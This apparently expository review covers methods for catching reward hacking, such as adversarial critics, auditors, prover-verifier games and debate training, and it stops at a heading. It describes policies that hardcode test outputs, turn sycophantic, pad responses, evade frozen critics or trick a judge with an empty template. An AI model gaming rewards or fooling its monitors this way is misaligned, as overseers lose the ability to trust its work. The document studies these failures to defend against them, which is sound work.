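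RLAC's saving in checks is better established than its gain in accuracy. In three repeat runs with the smaller model, RLAC averaged 0.831 and FactTune-FS 0.793, each with a standard deviation of just under 0.02. The larger model's gap of 0.022 is not much bigger than that variation. FactScore also supplied both the validator and the final test, so a false claim that FactScore wrongly accepts would pass both.

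The critic needed time to become useful. At first it often raised minor or mistaken objections, and the generator's FactScore dipped from 0.653 to 0.641 before rising. Freezing the critic let the generator learn to evade it.

On programming, Wu and colleagues started from two versions of a 7-billion-parameter coding model and averaged the scores from several benchmarks.

| Training | Base version | Instruction-tuned version |
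|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 55.1 |
| Reward model | 49.1 | 55.3 |
| Dataset's own tests | 52.3 | 55.9 |
| RLAC | 53.2 | 56.6 |

RLAC used 2,000 problems, about 9% as many as the other two methods. It ran 192,000 tests, while training on the dataset's own tests required 7.86 million. But such tests take little compute, and RLAC scored less than a point higher than that method. The reference solutions originally came from a model in the generator's own family. When Wu and colleagues replaced them with solutions by GPT-4o, the instruction-tuned version scored 56.5, so the gain doesn't depend on the generator and the validator sharing a model family.

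The validator's reliability matters much more. When Wu and colleagues replaced its rulings on biographies with random ones, the smaller model's FactScore fell to 0.607, below the 0.619 it had before any training.

### Tasks without a validator

Wu and colleagues seem optimistic in expecting their method to extend to stories and scientific writing, because they tested it only where checking Wikipedia or running a reference program could settle each objection. No such check can settle whether a story is dull or an argument misses the point. A developer can still verify parts of an objection, such as whether a quotation appears in the source or a sum is right, but a person or a model has to judge the rest.

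*RubricArmor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used an AI judge for this purpose. It started from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a language model writes for each question. The rubrics later serve as the proxy, and the reward for a response is the share of criteria it meets. If the rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, a response can place Paris in Asia and still get full reward.

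RubricArmor looks for such gaps before training begins. An attacking model writes a response and names a defect in it. The attack counts only if the response meets every criterion in the rubric and a separate quality judge confirms that the defect is present and makes the response substantially worse. Another model then revises the rubric. The system accepts the revision if it lowers the response's reward and a reviewing model finds that it catches the defect while preserving the other valid criteria. The process stops after seven rounds, or sooner if several rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

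The repaired rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, averaged over nine sets of comparisons, compared with 74.0% for the best rival method and 70.1% for rubrics that a model wrote directly from the question. When the system wrote test responses but didn't aim them at weaknesses in the rubric, accuracy fell to 72.8%. In later reinforcement learning, RubricArmor gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons.

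However, the quality judge isn't very independent of the attacker. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite ran all of the system's agents, including these two, while a different model applied the rubric. The two probably miss some of the same defects, which would then stay in the rubric. Yang and colleagues also prompted the attacker instead of training it. An attacker trained to get its attacks confirmed by the quality judge could learn to describe harmless features as serious defects. People would need to review a random sample of the confirmed attacks to notice this.

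### Disagreement between reward models

In 2016, Amodei and colleagues sketched a searching auditor that relied on human labels. Bukharin and colleagues thought those labels would be too expensive, so their method, Adv-RM, replaces the human with a second reward model.

The method trains a policy to attack a target reward model, whose score is $R_1$. The second model's score is $R_2$, and Bukharin and colleagues rescale both scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. For a prompt $x$ and a response $y$, the attacking policy earns

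$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y)=\begin{cases}R_1(x,y)-\lambda R_2(x,y) & \text{if } R_1(x,y)>T(x)\\ R_1(x,y)-C & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

The threshold $T(x)$ is the average score that the target gives to the starting model's responses to the same prompt. The constant $C$ ensures that a response below the threshold always gets a lower reward than one above it. A response therefore has to score above the threshold before a low score from the second model can increase its reward.

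The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12. A weight this large keeps the attacker from being rewarded when both models score a response well but one scores it higher. For example, suppose one response scores 5 on the target and 2 on the second model, and another scores 1 and $-2$. The gap is 3 in both cases, but with $\lambda=10$ the first response gets a reward of $-15$ and the second gets 21. In a simulated experiment with a larger reward model as the reference, 92.9% of attacks on training prompts passed the strict test. Weighting the two models equally cut this to 16.4%, and removing the threshold cut it to zero.

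The attacks then become training data for a new reward model:

1. Keep the responses that score above $T(x)$ on the target and for which $R_1-\lambda R_2$ is more than 1.96 standard deviations above its average for the starting model's responses.
2. Pair each one with an ordinary response to the same prompt that the target rates above average. Label the ordinary response as the better one.
3. Add about 1,000 of these pairs to the original human preference data, and train a new reward model from scratch.
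4. Attack the new reward model and repeat.

The attack stopped working after two rounds. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs made the final policy worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar to one another.

Nobody checks the labels in step 2, so the method depends on the attacks really being bad. To test this, Bukharin and colleagues attacked three leading reward models and had four people compare 50 pairs from each attack method without knowing which method had produced them. Two language models also judged a larger set of pairs.

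| Reward model under attack | Confirmed by people | Confirmed by DeepSeek-R1 | Confirmed by Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The attacks on Skywork often just repeated the prompt, and nearly everyone recognized them as bad. A developer who relied on Llama 405B alone would have concluded that most attacks on the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron model had failed, but people confirmed 83% of them. People did not confirm about a fifth of the attacks on the two Nemotron models. If the training pairs had a similar error rate, around 200 of the 1,000 labels would be doubtful.

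Retraining on the attacks made the reward model harder to exploit. Policies trained against it kept improving on the starting model for two to three times as many steps as policies trained against an ordinary reward model. Their best performance in the simulated experiment was only slightly higher, so retraining mainly delayed the decline. The whole process took 672 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training.

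*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found a similar benefit from combining adversarial training methods. Policies trained with the resulting reward models drifted less from their starting point, and an AI judge preferred their answers.

### Flaws that both reward models share

Adv-RM can't find a flaw that both reward models have. Suppose a response contains a confident falsehood and both models give it a score of 3. With $\lambda=10$, the attacker gets a reward of $3-30=-27$, so training steers it away from that kind of response. Even if the attacker produced one, the filter would discard it.

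The models are likely to share flaws when they learn from the same data. In the simulated experiment, the target and the second model differed only in the random seed that set the order of their training data. If the labels favoured long answers, both models would probably learn to favour them too. A second model with different training data and a different architecture should share fewer flaws, but it can still inherit a preference common among human raters.

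The second model can also be wrong when the target is right. If it rates an unusual but good response poorly, the attacker earns a high reward for writing that response, and step 2 labels it as the worse one. The new reward model then learns to rate good responses poorly.

Disagreement is a useful sign of poor quality only when it is extreme. In the simulated experiment, its correlation with the reference score was $-0.70$ among the attacks but only $-0.05$ among the starting model's ordinary responses. It is therefore a reasonable reward for an auditor that searches for strange outputs, but a poor one for an auditor that judges ordinary ones. Human checks on a random sample of the attacks would show how often the second model is wrong, but they would not reveal the shared flaws, because the attacker never submits examples of them.

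### Known answers

An answer key avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on either model. An auditor that searches for false approvals can earn a reward only when the proxy accepts something the key marks as wrong. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses a game of this kind, in which a generator corrupts correct reasoning steps and tries to make a reward model accept them. The payoffs depend on both the reward model's verdict and whether the step is really wrong.

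The simplest reward for an auditor that judges existing answers is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for an incorrect one. (*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* also trains its auditor as a classifier, but on the reward model's internal activations.) *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared this 0-or-1 reward with less direct ones on mathematics problems. There, a critic comments on an answer and a second, fixed model revises the answer in response.

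When Xi and colleagues rewarded the critic whenever the revised answer was correct, it became conservative. The reviser spoiled fewer right answers but didn't get much better at correcting wrong ones. The researchers also tried a reward of 1 when a wrong answer became right and 0.2 when a right answer stayed right. This made the critic aggressive, so the reviser corrected more wrong answers, but the reward did little to stop it from spoiling right ones. Under each reward, the critic got better at recognising one kind of answer, right or wrong, and worse at recognising the other.

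Their solution was to train the critic in two stages. In the first, the critic earned a reward only for correct verdicts. In the second, it earned a reward for correct revisions, plus a smaller one for correct verdicts and a penalty for drifting from the first-stage model. With a 3-billion-parameter model on a standard mathematics benchmark, this critic gave the correct verdict 82.8% of the time, and the revised answers were right 48.6% of the time. The best critic trained on indirect rewards scored 69.3% and 46.1%. Without a critic, the model answered only 36.9% of the problems correctly, so a critic that called every answer wrong would have given the correct verdict 63.1% of the time, only slightly less often than the best critic trained on indirect rewards.

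A developer who has an answer key could train the policy on it directly, so the reason to train an auditor instead is to use it later on tasks that have no key. On two further sets of mathematics problems, the 3-billion-parameter critic raised accuracy from 70.7% to 78.3% and from 15.1% to 16.8%. This is some evidence that the critic transfers to new problems, but it doesn't show that the critic would work on code or essays.

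An answer key can also create a new way to cheat if an AI judge applies it. *Debate as Reward* (2026) describes a model trained to propose scientific ideas and a judge that compared each proposal with a real paper's abstract. The model learned to submit an empty template with a placeholder where the idea should go. The judge filled in the idea from the abstract, decided that it matched and gave full reward. Average reward stayed near zero for the first six passes through the training data, then climbed to almost 1 by the eleventh. The researchers found the trick by reading outputs that had earned full reward, and fixed it by changing the judge. A program that compares final answers can't fill in a blank this way. If the task needs an AI judge, the judge could write down what the submission proposes before it sees the key.

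### Recognising a wrong answer and convincing the judge

A critic that recognises a wrong answer may still be unable to persuade the judge. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* separated these two skills in a side experiment. The researchers used known answers to train only the critic, keeping fixed the model that wrote the solutions. One version rewarded the critic when its own verdict on the solution was correct, and the other rewarded it for leading the judge to the correct verdict.

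The critic that gave its own verdicts learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, including on problems outside its training set. The critic that had to convince the judge improved only slowly. The two learning curves aren't directly comparable because the rewards measure different things, but the experiment shows that the model could learn to recognise errors. The researchers suggest that the judge may have been too noisy to give a clear signal, or may have stuck too closely to its first assessment, but they didn't test either explanation.

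Noise alone could slow learning a great deal. Suppose a good critique raises the chance of a correct verdict from 60% to 65%. With one vote per critique, the difference would reach two standard errors after about 750 critiques of each kind. A critic rewarded directly from the answer key gets 1 for every correct verdict and 0 for every incorrect one, which is much easier to learn from.

Convincing the judge also differed from an ordinary debate, because the critic had to defend correct solutions as well as attack wrong ones. A critic that earns $1-r$ only has to attack, and can do so by exploiting the judge's weaknesses. If true objections rarely change the judge's verdict, such a critic gains little by finding them.

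A developer in this position could drop the judge and use the auditor's verdict as the reward. This would use what the auditor has learned, but it would also make the auditor the proxy, and the policy would start learning to fool it. Where the task allows, requiring objections that the judge can test, such as an input that crashes a program, is safer. Even a judge that discounts the auditor's arguments can confirm the failure by running the input.

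## Keeping the auditor from learning only known failures

A critic trained to find inputs that crash a program will mostly try the kinds of input that worked in training. Auditors that classify or search have the same weakness. They can do very well on the failures they learned from and still miss most of a new policy's failures.

| What the auditor learns | Example | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A list of tricks | It flags flattery and padding but passes an invented citation | Reward the search for variety, and withhold some failure types to measure the gap |
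| The current opponent's habits | It catches the latest attacker and forgets an earlier one | Keep past opponents' outputs in the training data, and keep training as the policy changes |
| A quirk of how the negative examples were made | One model wrote all the bad examples, so it recognises that model's style | Take good and bad examples from the same source, and test on examples that break the link |

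*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) describes a method that detects and penalises behaviours that exploit the reward model during a training run. The researchers then used the final list of these behaviours, with outputs that showed each one, to train a new reward model. A policy trained against the new model still improved at first and then got worse on the benchmark MindEval, while its reward kept rising. Most of its exploits were different from those in the first run.

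### Inserted and natural bugs

The quickest way to get labelled failures is to create them deliberately. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, did this at OpenAI to train CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model that reviews code. Contractors inserted bugs into code that ChatGPT had written, and described each bug as if they had caught it in a review. The team asked for bugs that an existing critic missed at least once in three attempts. Contractors could run this critic on the edited code, and the team updated it twice during the project. Contractors then rated critiques of the edited code. The team trained a reward model to predict these ratings, and used it to train the new critic with reinforcement learning.

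Edited code might carry a telltale sign unrelated to correctness. To check, the team trained classifiers to tell edited code from unedited code, and small models did poorly. This test takes little compute and is worth copying, because if a small classifier can easily separate the bad examples from the good ones, an auditor can probably do so too without learning anything about errors.

Passing the test doesn't mean that the bugs are the right ones. The inserted bugs were more severe than the natural mistakes in the team's test set and harder for people to spot, and McAleese and colleagues found that CriticGPT learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among them. Contractors preferred its critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs and 63% of the time on natural ones. (The natural set contained only mistakes that a human rater had already caught, so it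 isn't a fair sample of natural mistakes either.)

Still, inserted bugs were very useful for training. Critics trained only on critiques of unedited code did much worse on both inserted and natural bugs in an automated evaluation, probably because raters disagree more when they have no known bug to look for. Some of the skill carried over to other tasks. The team ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of which wasn't code. When it reported a problem, contractors who read the critique confirmed a substantial one 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater marked down only 6% of such answers by as much. The comparison somewhat favors the critic because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged. A sensible compromise is to train mostly on inserted failures and test on natural ones.

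### Prover-verifier games

Contractors can only insert bugs they think of. In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained a model to produce the failures instead. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school mathematics problems. It earned reward for convincing solutions that were right when in the helpful role, and for convincing solutions that were wrong when in the sneaky role. A smaller model, the verifier, scored how likely each solution was to be right. The researchers used known answers to label solutions as right or wrong.

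Training went in rounds:

1. Train a verifier, from its original starting point, on solutions from the base prover and from the provers of previous rounds, half of them right and half wrong.
2. Train a prover, also from its original starting point, against that verifier.
3. Add the new prover's solutions to the mixture and repeat.

Only the mixture carries over between rounds, so the verifier learns the old tricks again each time and has little chance to forget them.

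The sneaky prover needed more steps to fool each new verifier. But it shared its weights with the helpful prover, which might have held it back, so Kirchner and colleagues attacked each verifier with fresh provers that had no helpful role, using three different rewards. After the first round, no attack succeeded within 8,000 steps when the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's pretraining compute. Two of the three attacks kept succeeding until the fifth round when it had a thousandth.

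They also tried a simpler scheme in which the prover had no assigned role and earned reward only for convincing the verifier. Over the rounds, the verifier generally resisted this kind of prover for longer, but its resistance to sneaky provers increased only in some cases. An auditor can thus become robust to the attack it trains against without becoming robust to a slightly different one.

The game also produced a clear case of an auditor learning a quirk of its negative examples. One version of the reward put correctness first, so a helpful solution earned nothing for being convincing unless it was right, and a sneaky one earned nothing unless it was wrong. The two roles drifted into different styles, and a very small classifier could tell them apart throughout training. A verifier could then get most labels right by recognising the style, and its robustness didn't consistently improve.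 The reward that worked best penalised any solution that the verifier found less convincing than average, whatever its role, which probably pushed both roles towards the same style. Under that reward, the small classifier's AUC was close to 1 at the end of the first round and about 0.5 in the last. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random example of one kind above a random example of the other, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.)

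A verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. Kirchner and colleagues suspect that a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a similar model, although poorly chosen training settings could also explain the result. These results all come from one easy dataset with an answer key.

### Searching for variety

An attacker rewarded for each failure it finds can keep earning reward by repeating the first one. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (2026) measured this with a model trained to write image questions that another model would answer wrongly. Without a reward for varied wording, as many as 66.7% of its questions exposed a failure, but it relied on a few templates, such as questions starting with "How many". With that reward, the rate fell to 47.6%, but the questions covered a much wider range of weaknesses. A separate reward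 for varied meaning raised the number of skills in which it found failures from 108 to 118.

The success rate is a poor measure of a search meant to train an auditor, because a thousand failures at counting teach the auditor only about counting. The same problem may have affected Adv-RM's work with reward models, since adding many more than 1,000 attacks to the training data made the final policy worse. Variety in wording is only a rough measure of variety in causes, because a searcher can phrase one exploit in many ways. A better measure is the number of separate changes to the proxy needed to fix everything the search found.

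*RewardExplainer* (2026) comes closer to this by grouping a reward model's flaws by cause. It generated explanations for the scores of 50 pairs of responses, filtered them with counterfactual tests, and merged those that passed into six suspected weaknesses, including high scores for redundant elaboration, prestigious-sounding language and quantified uncertainty. Fine-tuning on examples of such weaknesses improved three reward models' results on two benchmarks of reward hacking and judge bias. But those benchmarks are fixed, and a reward model that does well on a fixed test can still fail once a policy trains against it.

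### Adversarial Reward Auditing

*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, by Beigi, Jin and colleagues, combines a trained attacker with a store of its past outputs. A language model called the hacker first learns to exploit the reward model, which stays frozen throughout, while an auditor learns to recognise the exploits. The trained auditor then adjusts the reward for an ordinary policy.

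The auditor's input is $h$, the 4,096 numbers that the reward model computes just before its final score, rather than the response itself. Its output $A(h)$ estimates the probability that the response is genuine. The idea is that an exploit and a good answer can get the same score and still produce different values of $h$.

For a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, the hacker earns

$$R(x,y)+\lambda_A\log A^*(h),$$

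minus a KL penalty for drifting from its starting point. $R$ is the reward model's score, $A^*$ is a slow-moving copy of the auditor, and $\lambda_A$ is 0.5. If the auditor gives the response a 90% chance of being genuine, the second term costs the hacker only 0.05. At 21%, it costs 0.78.

Nothing in this formula requires the response to be bad. An excellent answer also gets a high score and a high probability, so labelling all of the hacker's outputs as exploits would teach the auditor to reject some good work. Beigi and colleagues filter them using the preference data, which has a preferred and a rejected response for each prompt. In the reward model's internal space, the arrow from the rejected response to the preferred one gives a direction of improvement. Let $C$ be the cosine of the angle between that arrow and the arrow from the rejected response to the hacker's. Let $G$ be the amount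 by which the hacker's score exceeds the preferred response's score, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected scores, or 0 if it doesn't exceed it. The filter uses

$$S=(1-C)\,G.$$

Suppose the rejected response scores 1, the preferred one 2 and the hacker's 4, so that $G=2$. If the hacker's response lies almost in the direction of improvement, with $C=0.9$, then $S$ is 0.2. If it lies in an unrelated direction, with $C=0.1$, then $S$ is 1.8, and the response is a much better candidate for a negative example. The positive examples are preferred responses that also pass task-specific checks.

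Three mechanisms keep the two models from overfitting to each other:

- **Update schedule.** For the first 200 steps, the auditor updates once for every five hacker updates. After that, it updates only when its average estimate for the hacker's recent outputs is above 0.5, which means that the hacker is fooling it.
- **Replay buffer.** The buffer holds 1,000 past outputs that had a high $S$ and still fooled the auditor. Each training batch mixes some of them with new outputs.
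- **Slow-moving target.** After each update, $A^*$ keeps 99.5% of its old weights and takes 0.5% from the current auditor, so it takes about 140 updates to absorb half of a change. The hacker therefore can't chase every passing quirk of the auditor.

The size of the buffer of past outputs seems to matter. The final policy cheated on 25.0% of coding tasks when the buffer held only 250 outputs, compared with 18.4% when it held 1,000 and 18.1% when it held 2,000. But a full buffer discards outputs that the auditor now catches easily, so it may protect less against forgetting than the mixture of past provers that Kirchner and colleagues used.

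### The gated reward

In the second stage, a policy trains on

$$R_{\text{gated}}=R(x,y)\cdot A(h)^{\gamma},$$

where $\gamma$ is 2 for sycophancy and length and 3 for code. Beigi and colleagues compared 500 genuine responses with 500 exploits, all with high scores from the reward model. The genuine ones had an average score of 0.91 and an average auditor estimate of 0.89. The exploits averaged 0.89 and 0.21. For responses with exactly these values and $\gamma=2$, the gated rewards are

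$$0.91\times0.89^2\approx0.72 \quad\text{and}\quad 0.89\times0.21^2\approx0.04.$$

The gap grows from 0.02 to 0.68. GPT-4, reading the text of the same responses, separated the two groups less well, with averages of 0.78 and 0.34. However, the auditor probably had an advantage, because the genuine responses came from the same pool as its positive training examples.

An exploit that the auditor wrongly gives an estimate of 0.95 would earn $0.89\times0.95^2\approx0.80$, more than the genuine response. The gate removes the incentive for exploits that the auditor recognises but leaves a strong incentive for those it misses. The formula also needs positive scores, because multiplying a negative score by a small number would reduce the penalty.

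### Results for one model

These results are for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming includes hardcoding the expected outputs of visible tests.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness | Response length | Code gaming | Passes held-out tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 tokens | 3.8% | 31.6% |
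| Reward model alone | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 tokens | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 tokens | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Adv-RM | 47.6% | 72.8 | 198 tokens | 36.4% | 37.3% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's outputs | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 tokens | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 tokens | 18.4% | 38.4% |

The auditor kept nearly all of the gain in helpfulness and removed most of the sycophancy. Retraining the reward model on the same hacker's outputs did less, so the data alone doesn't explain the gate's benefit. Beigi and colleagues argue that a retrained reward model is a one-time fix that the policy can eventually learn to evade. But the auditor is also frozen while the policy trains. They argue that this is safe because the auditor has already faced a hacker that was trying to evade it. Even with the auditor, the policy gamed almost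 five times as many coding tasks after reinforcement learning as before.

The labels are another weakness. Geometry and automatic metrics determine what counts as an exploit, and GPT-4 classified the code gaming, so the results are weak evidence of what people would reject. If human raters preferred confident falsehoods, the direction of improvement would point towards confidence, and an exploit that followed it would look like a genuine improvement. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such failures.

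### Testing for label leakage

Since $S$ depends on the direction of improvement, the auditor might have learned only to measure a response's angle to that direction. To test this, Beigi and colleagues built a set where the angle misleads, because the genuine responses pointed away from that direction and the confirmed exploits pointed along it.

| Detector | AUC on the ordinary test | AUC when the angle misleads |
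|---|---|---|
| The angle alone | 0.64 | 0.43 |
| Auditor with negatives chosen by angle ($C$) | 0.70 | 0.57 |
| Auditor with negatives chosen by excess reward ($G$) | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Auditor with negatives chosen by $S$ | 0.82 | 0.79 |

The full auditor's performance fell only slightly, so it wasn't relying mainly on the angle. Excess reward alone worked almost as well, and choosing negatives with task-specific checks gave 0.80, so the geometry adds only a modest improvement.

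These tests don't rule out the shortcut that appeared in the prover-verifier games. The positive examples came from the preference data and the negative ones came from the hacker, so the auditor could partly be recognising the hacker's style. The auditor can't have rejected everything a model wrote, or the final policy would have earned little reward and learned little. A direct test would use good responses written by the hacker and exploits from another source.

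### Transfer between kinds of exploit

Reward hacking spread from one task to another. Training a hacker only on code gaming raised its sycophancy rate from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training only on sycophancy raised the code gaming rate from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Detection transferred less evenly. An auditor trained on sycophancy or length recognised exploits of the other kind with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, close to the 0.79 to 0.82 it achieved on its own kind. Whenever code was on one side of the transfer, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62. Policies trained under each auditor showed a similar pattern:

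| Auditor trained on | Sycophancy | Response length | Code gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No auditor | 72.4% | 347 tokens | 61.3% |
| Sycophancy | 38.4% | 178 tokens | 48.2% |
| Length | 42.1% | 162 tokens | 51.6% |
| Code | 54.8% | 246 tokens | 19.6% |
| All three | 39.2% | 165 tokens | 21.4% |

Beigi and colleagues describe the transfer to code as weaker but still meaningful, which may overstate it. The sycophancy auditor cut code gaming by 13 points, but training under the auditor includes a KL penalty, and in the main results a KL penalty alone also cut code gaming by 13 points. The auditor itself may therefore have contributed almost nothing.

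In these results, the auditor appears to generalise well when only length exploits are withheld from training, but poorly when only code gaming is. The withheld type should therefore be as different as possible from the others.

### Frozen and co-trained critics

An auditor that generalises well when training ends can still fall behind a policy that keeps learning. Wu and colleagues tested this in RLAC by freezing the critic while the generator trained. These are the results for eight-sentence biographies by their smaller model:

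| Critic | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FactScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 19.6 | 12.1 | 0.619 |
| Frozen | 17.8 | 3.8 | 0.825 |
| Co-trained | 21.6 | 4.8 | 0.817 |

The frozen critic led to a higher FactScore and fewer errors than the co-trained critic. The generator achieved this partly by stating less, since its biographies also lost correct facts, while the co-trained critic led to more correct facts. A developer who cares only about avoiding errors might prefer the frozen critic's result. But the frozen critic had largely stopped working. About 81% of the facts it objected to were true, even though the biographies still contained nearly four errors each. About 60% of the facts the co-trained critic objected to were true after 16 rounds.

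On programming, the share of the frozen critic's test inputs that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the co-trained critic's share stayed above 39%. The generator passed 92.1% of problems when trained against the frozen critic and 93.3% when trained against the co-trained one. Those scores correspond to the HumanEval benchmark, which has 164 problems, so the difference is about two problems and is weaker evidence for co-training than the decline in bug detection.

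*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* concludes that co-training is essential, because preliminary debates with frozen critics did no better than training without a critic. The paper gives no figures for these trials. The frozen critics were also API models that had never been trained as critics against this policy, so the comparison can't separate the harm of freezing a trained critic from the harm of never training one.

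In the main runs, which trained both roles together, the researchers also played each side's checkpoints against slightly earlier and later opponents. They saw no clear cycling, in which a model repeatedly forgets and relearns the same tricks. But the checkpoints in each match were at most 5% of the training run apart, so the test would not have shown whether a critic had forgotten something it learned much earlier.

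In Arcadia Alignment's best-of-n test, by contrast, optimising the critic had no clear benefit. This is compatible with the earlier finding, because best-of-n selects from a fixed pool of answers, so the policy never learns to avoid what the critic looks for. Co-training probably helps mainly by letting the critic keep up with a policy that does learn this, which matters more the longer training lasts.

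### Withholding a failure and attacking afresh

A developer can test for overfitting before relying on an auditor in a long run:

1. Sort the confirmed failures by cause and withhold one type completely. Remove it from the search's examples and the auditor's prompt as well as from the training data.
2. Train the auditor against its usual attacker, then freeze it.
3. Measure how often it catches the withheld type, and how often it flags good outputs from the same source. For comparison, train a second auditor that has seen every type.
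4. Train a fresh searcher from the original starting model against the proxy and the frozen auditor together. Reward it for outputs that both of them pass, and apply the reference judgment to a random sample.
5. Record how many steps it takes before, say, 20% of the sampled outputs are confirmed failures. Repeat with other random seeds and at least one different reward formula.
6. Add the new failures to the training data, withhold a different type and start again.

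Small samples will give an imprecise estimate of the auditor's catch rate. If the auditor catches 20 of 50 withheld failures, the 95% confidence interval for that rate runs from about 26% to 54%.

The fresh searcher is necessary because the original attacker's failure is weak evidence that the auditor works well. The two have adapted to each other throughout training, and the attacker may have settled into a narrow style that the auditor always flags, which leaves it with no successful attempts to learn from. A new model can start from an exploit that the old one abandoned or never tried. The final policy in Adversarial Reward Auditing provides a mild version of this test, because it starts from the original model and receives more reward when the auditor's estimate rises. Its 18.4% rate of code gaming is therefore better evidence of how well the auditor works than the hacker's failures are.

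Even a fresh searcher can miss a flaw that exists. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) planted biases in a judge, such as extra credit for self-praise or for certain words, and trained policies against it. In two of the eight settings, the policy never exploited the planted bias. The researchers suspect that the rewarded behaviour was too rare in those tasks for training to find it. If the starting model produces an exploit once in 100,000 outputs, an attack that samples 50,000 has about a 61% chance of never seeing it. Planting a known flaw in the proxy is therefore a useful check on the searcher, because if it can't find that flaw, its failure to find others offers no reassurance that they are absent.

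The environment can also change after the test. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) used an automated search to design an extra reward that helped a simple agent on its training tasks and on one new task. When the agent was given a reset action that was not available during the search, its learning collapsed, and it did worse than an agent without the extra reward. A developer who gives a policy a new tool should run the fresh attack again with that tool available.

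## Training against a debate and watching whether the judge holds

A new attack tests a fixed auditor, but in debate training the policy and the critic keep adapting to each other and to the judge. To find out whether the judge stays accurate, researchers have to run the training on problems with known answers and compare the judge's verdicts with those answers as training proceeds. The main evidence of this kind comes from the Google DeepMind experiment in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (August 2026). An earlier, smaller experiment tested whether training makes debaters more useful to a judge.

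### Training debaters on assigned sides

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) had two copies of an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model argue about short stories. One copy defended the right answer to a multiple-choice question and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo fine-tuned on earlier human verdicts, could read only the passages of the story that the debaters quoted. The reward for each speech was the judge's final confidence in the speaker's answer, so training needed no answer key.

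The judge picked the right answer 4 percentage points more often with the fully trained debaters than with the same models before this training. Arnesen and colleagues also trained consultants, who argued for one answer unopposed. After training, the judge sided with the consultants about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but the judge's accuracy didn't improve. Trained debaters quoted almost twice as many words from the story as untrained ones, while trained consultants quoted fewer.

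Refuting the opponent's claims seemed to contribute little. Averaged over training, the judge was right 77% of the time after a debate and 75% of the time after reading, side by side, the arguments of two consultants who hadn't seen each other's. The judge was as accurate after one-round debates, in which neither debater could reply, as after two-round debates. It seems to have benefited mostly from seeing evidence for both answers.

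Arnesen and colleagues couldn't test whether debate teaches a model to give better answers, because their debaters couldn't choose a side. The Google DeepMind researchers instead let the policy write its own answer and measured how often that answer was right.

### The Google DeepMind set-up

The policy was a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model, and the judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong secondary-school students, and were split evenly between training and validation. The judge could solve 66.7% of the validation problems itself. The policy began slightly below that level and soon passed it, so for most of the run a weaker model was judging a stronger one.

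This setup resembles the future the researchers expect, in which today's models supervise the next generation. It less closely resembles people supervising a superhuman system, because the judge and the policy have similar designs and training data, and people may make different kinds of mistakes.

They compared four training methods:

| Method | What the judge reads | Reward for the answer |
|---|---|---|
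| No critic | The answer | Share of eight votes that approve it |
| Critic | The answer and a critique | The same |
| Critic and rebuttal | The answer, a critique and a reply | The same |
| Answer key | Nothing, as there is no judge | 1 if the final answer is right, otherwise 0 |

The answer-key run shows roughly how much the policy could learn from a perfect reward. The other three methods used the known answers only for measurement. The critic's reward was the share of the votes that the policy lost. A critique over the word limit lost reward in proportion to the excess. Both roles could reason privately at any length, and neither the judge nor the opponent saw that reasoning.

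One set of weights played both roles, with a different prompt for each. Training on a problem went as follows:

1. Choose one turn of the debate at random, such as the critique.
2. Generate the turns before it once and keep them fixed.
3. Write several versions of the chosen turn, and continue the debate from each one to the end.
4. Have the judge vote on each finished debate.
5. Update the model on the chosen turn only.

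This lets the algorithm compare several critiques of the same answer, or several answers to the same problem. With two turns, about half of each batch trains the model to solve problems and the rest trains it to criticise answers.

Three runs had no critic and differed only in their random seeds, and one run used the answer key. The main results with a critic combine four runs, three with word limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and a fourth with a different prompt for the critic. Combining runs with different settings is slightly risky, but the researchers found that these four varied about as much as the three runs without a critic.

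### Peak accuracy and what came after it

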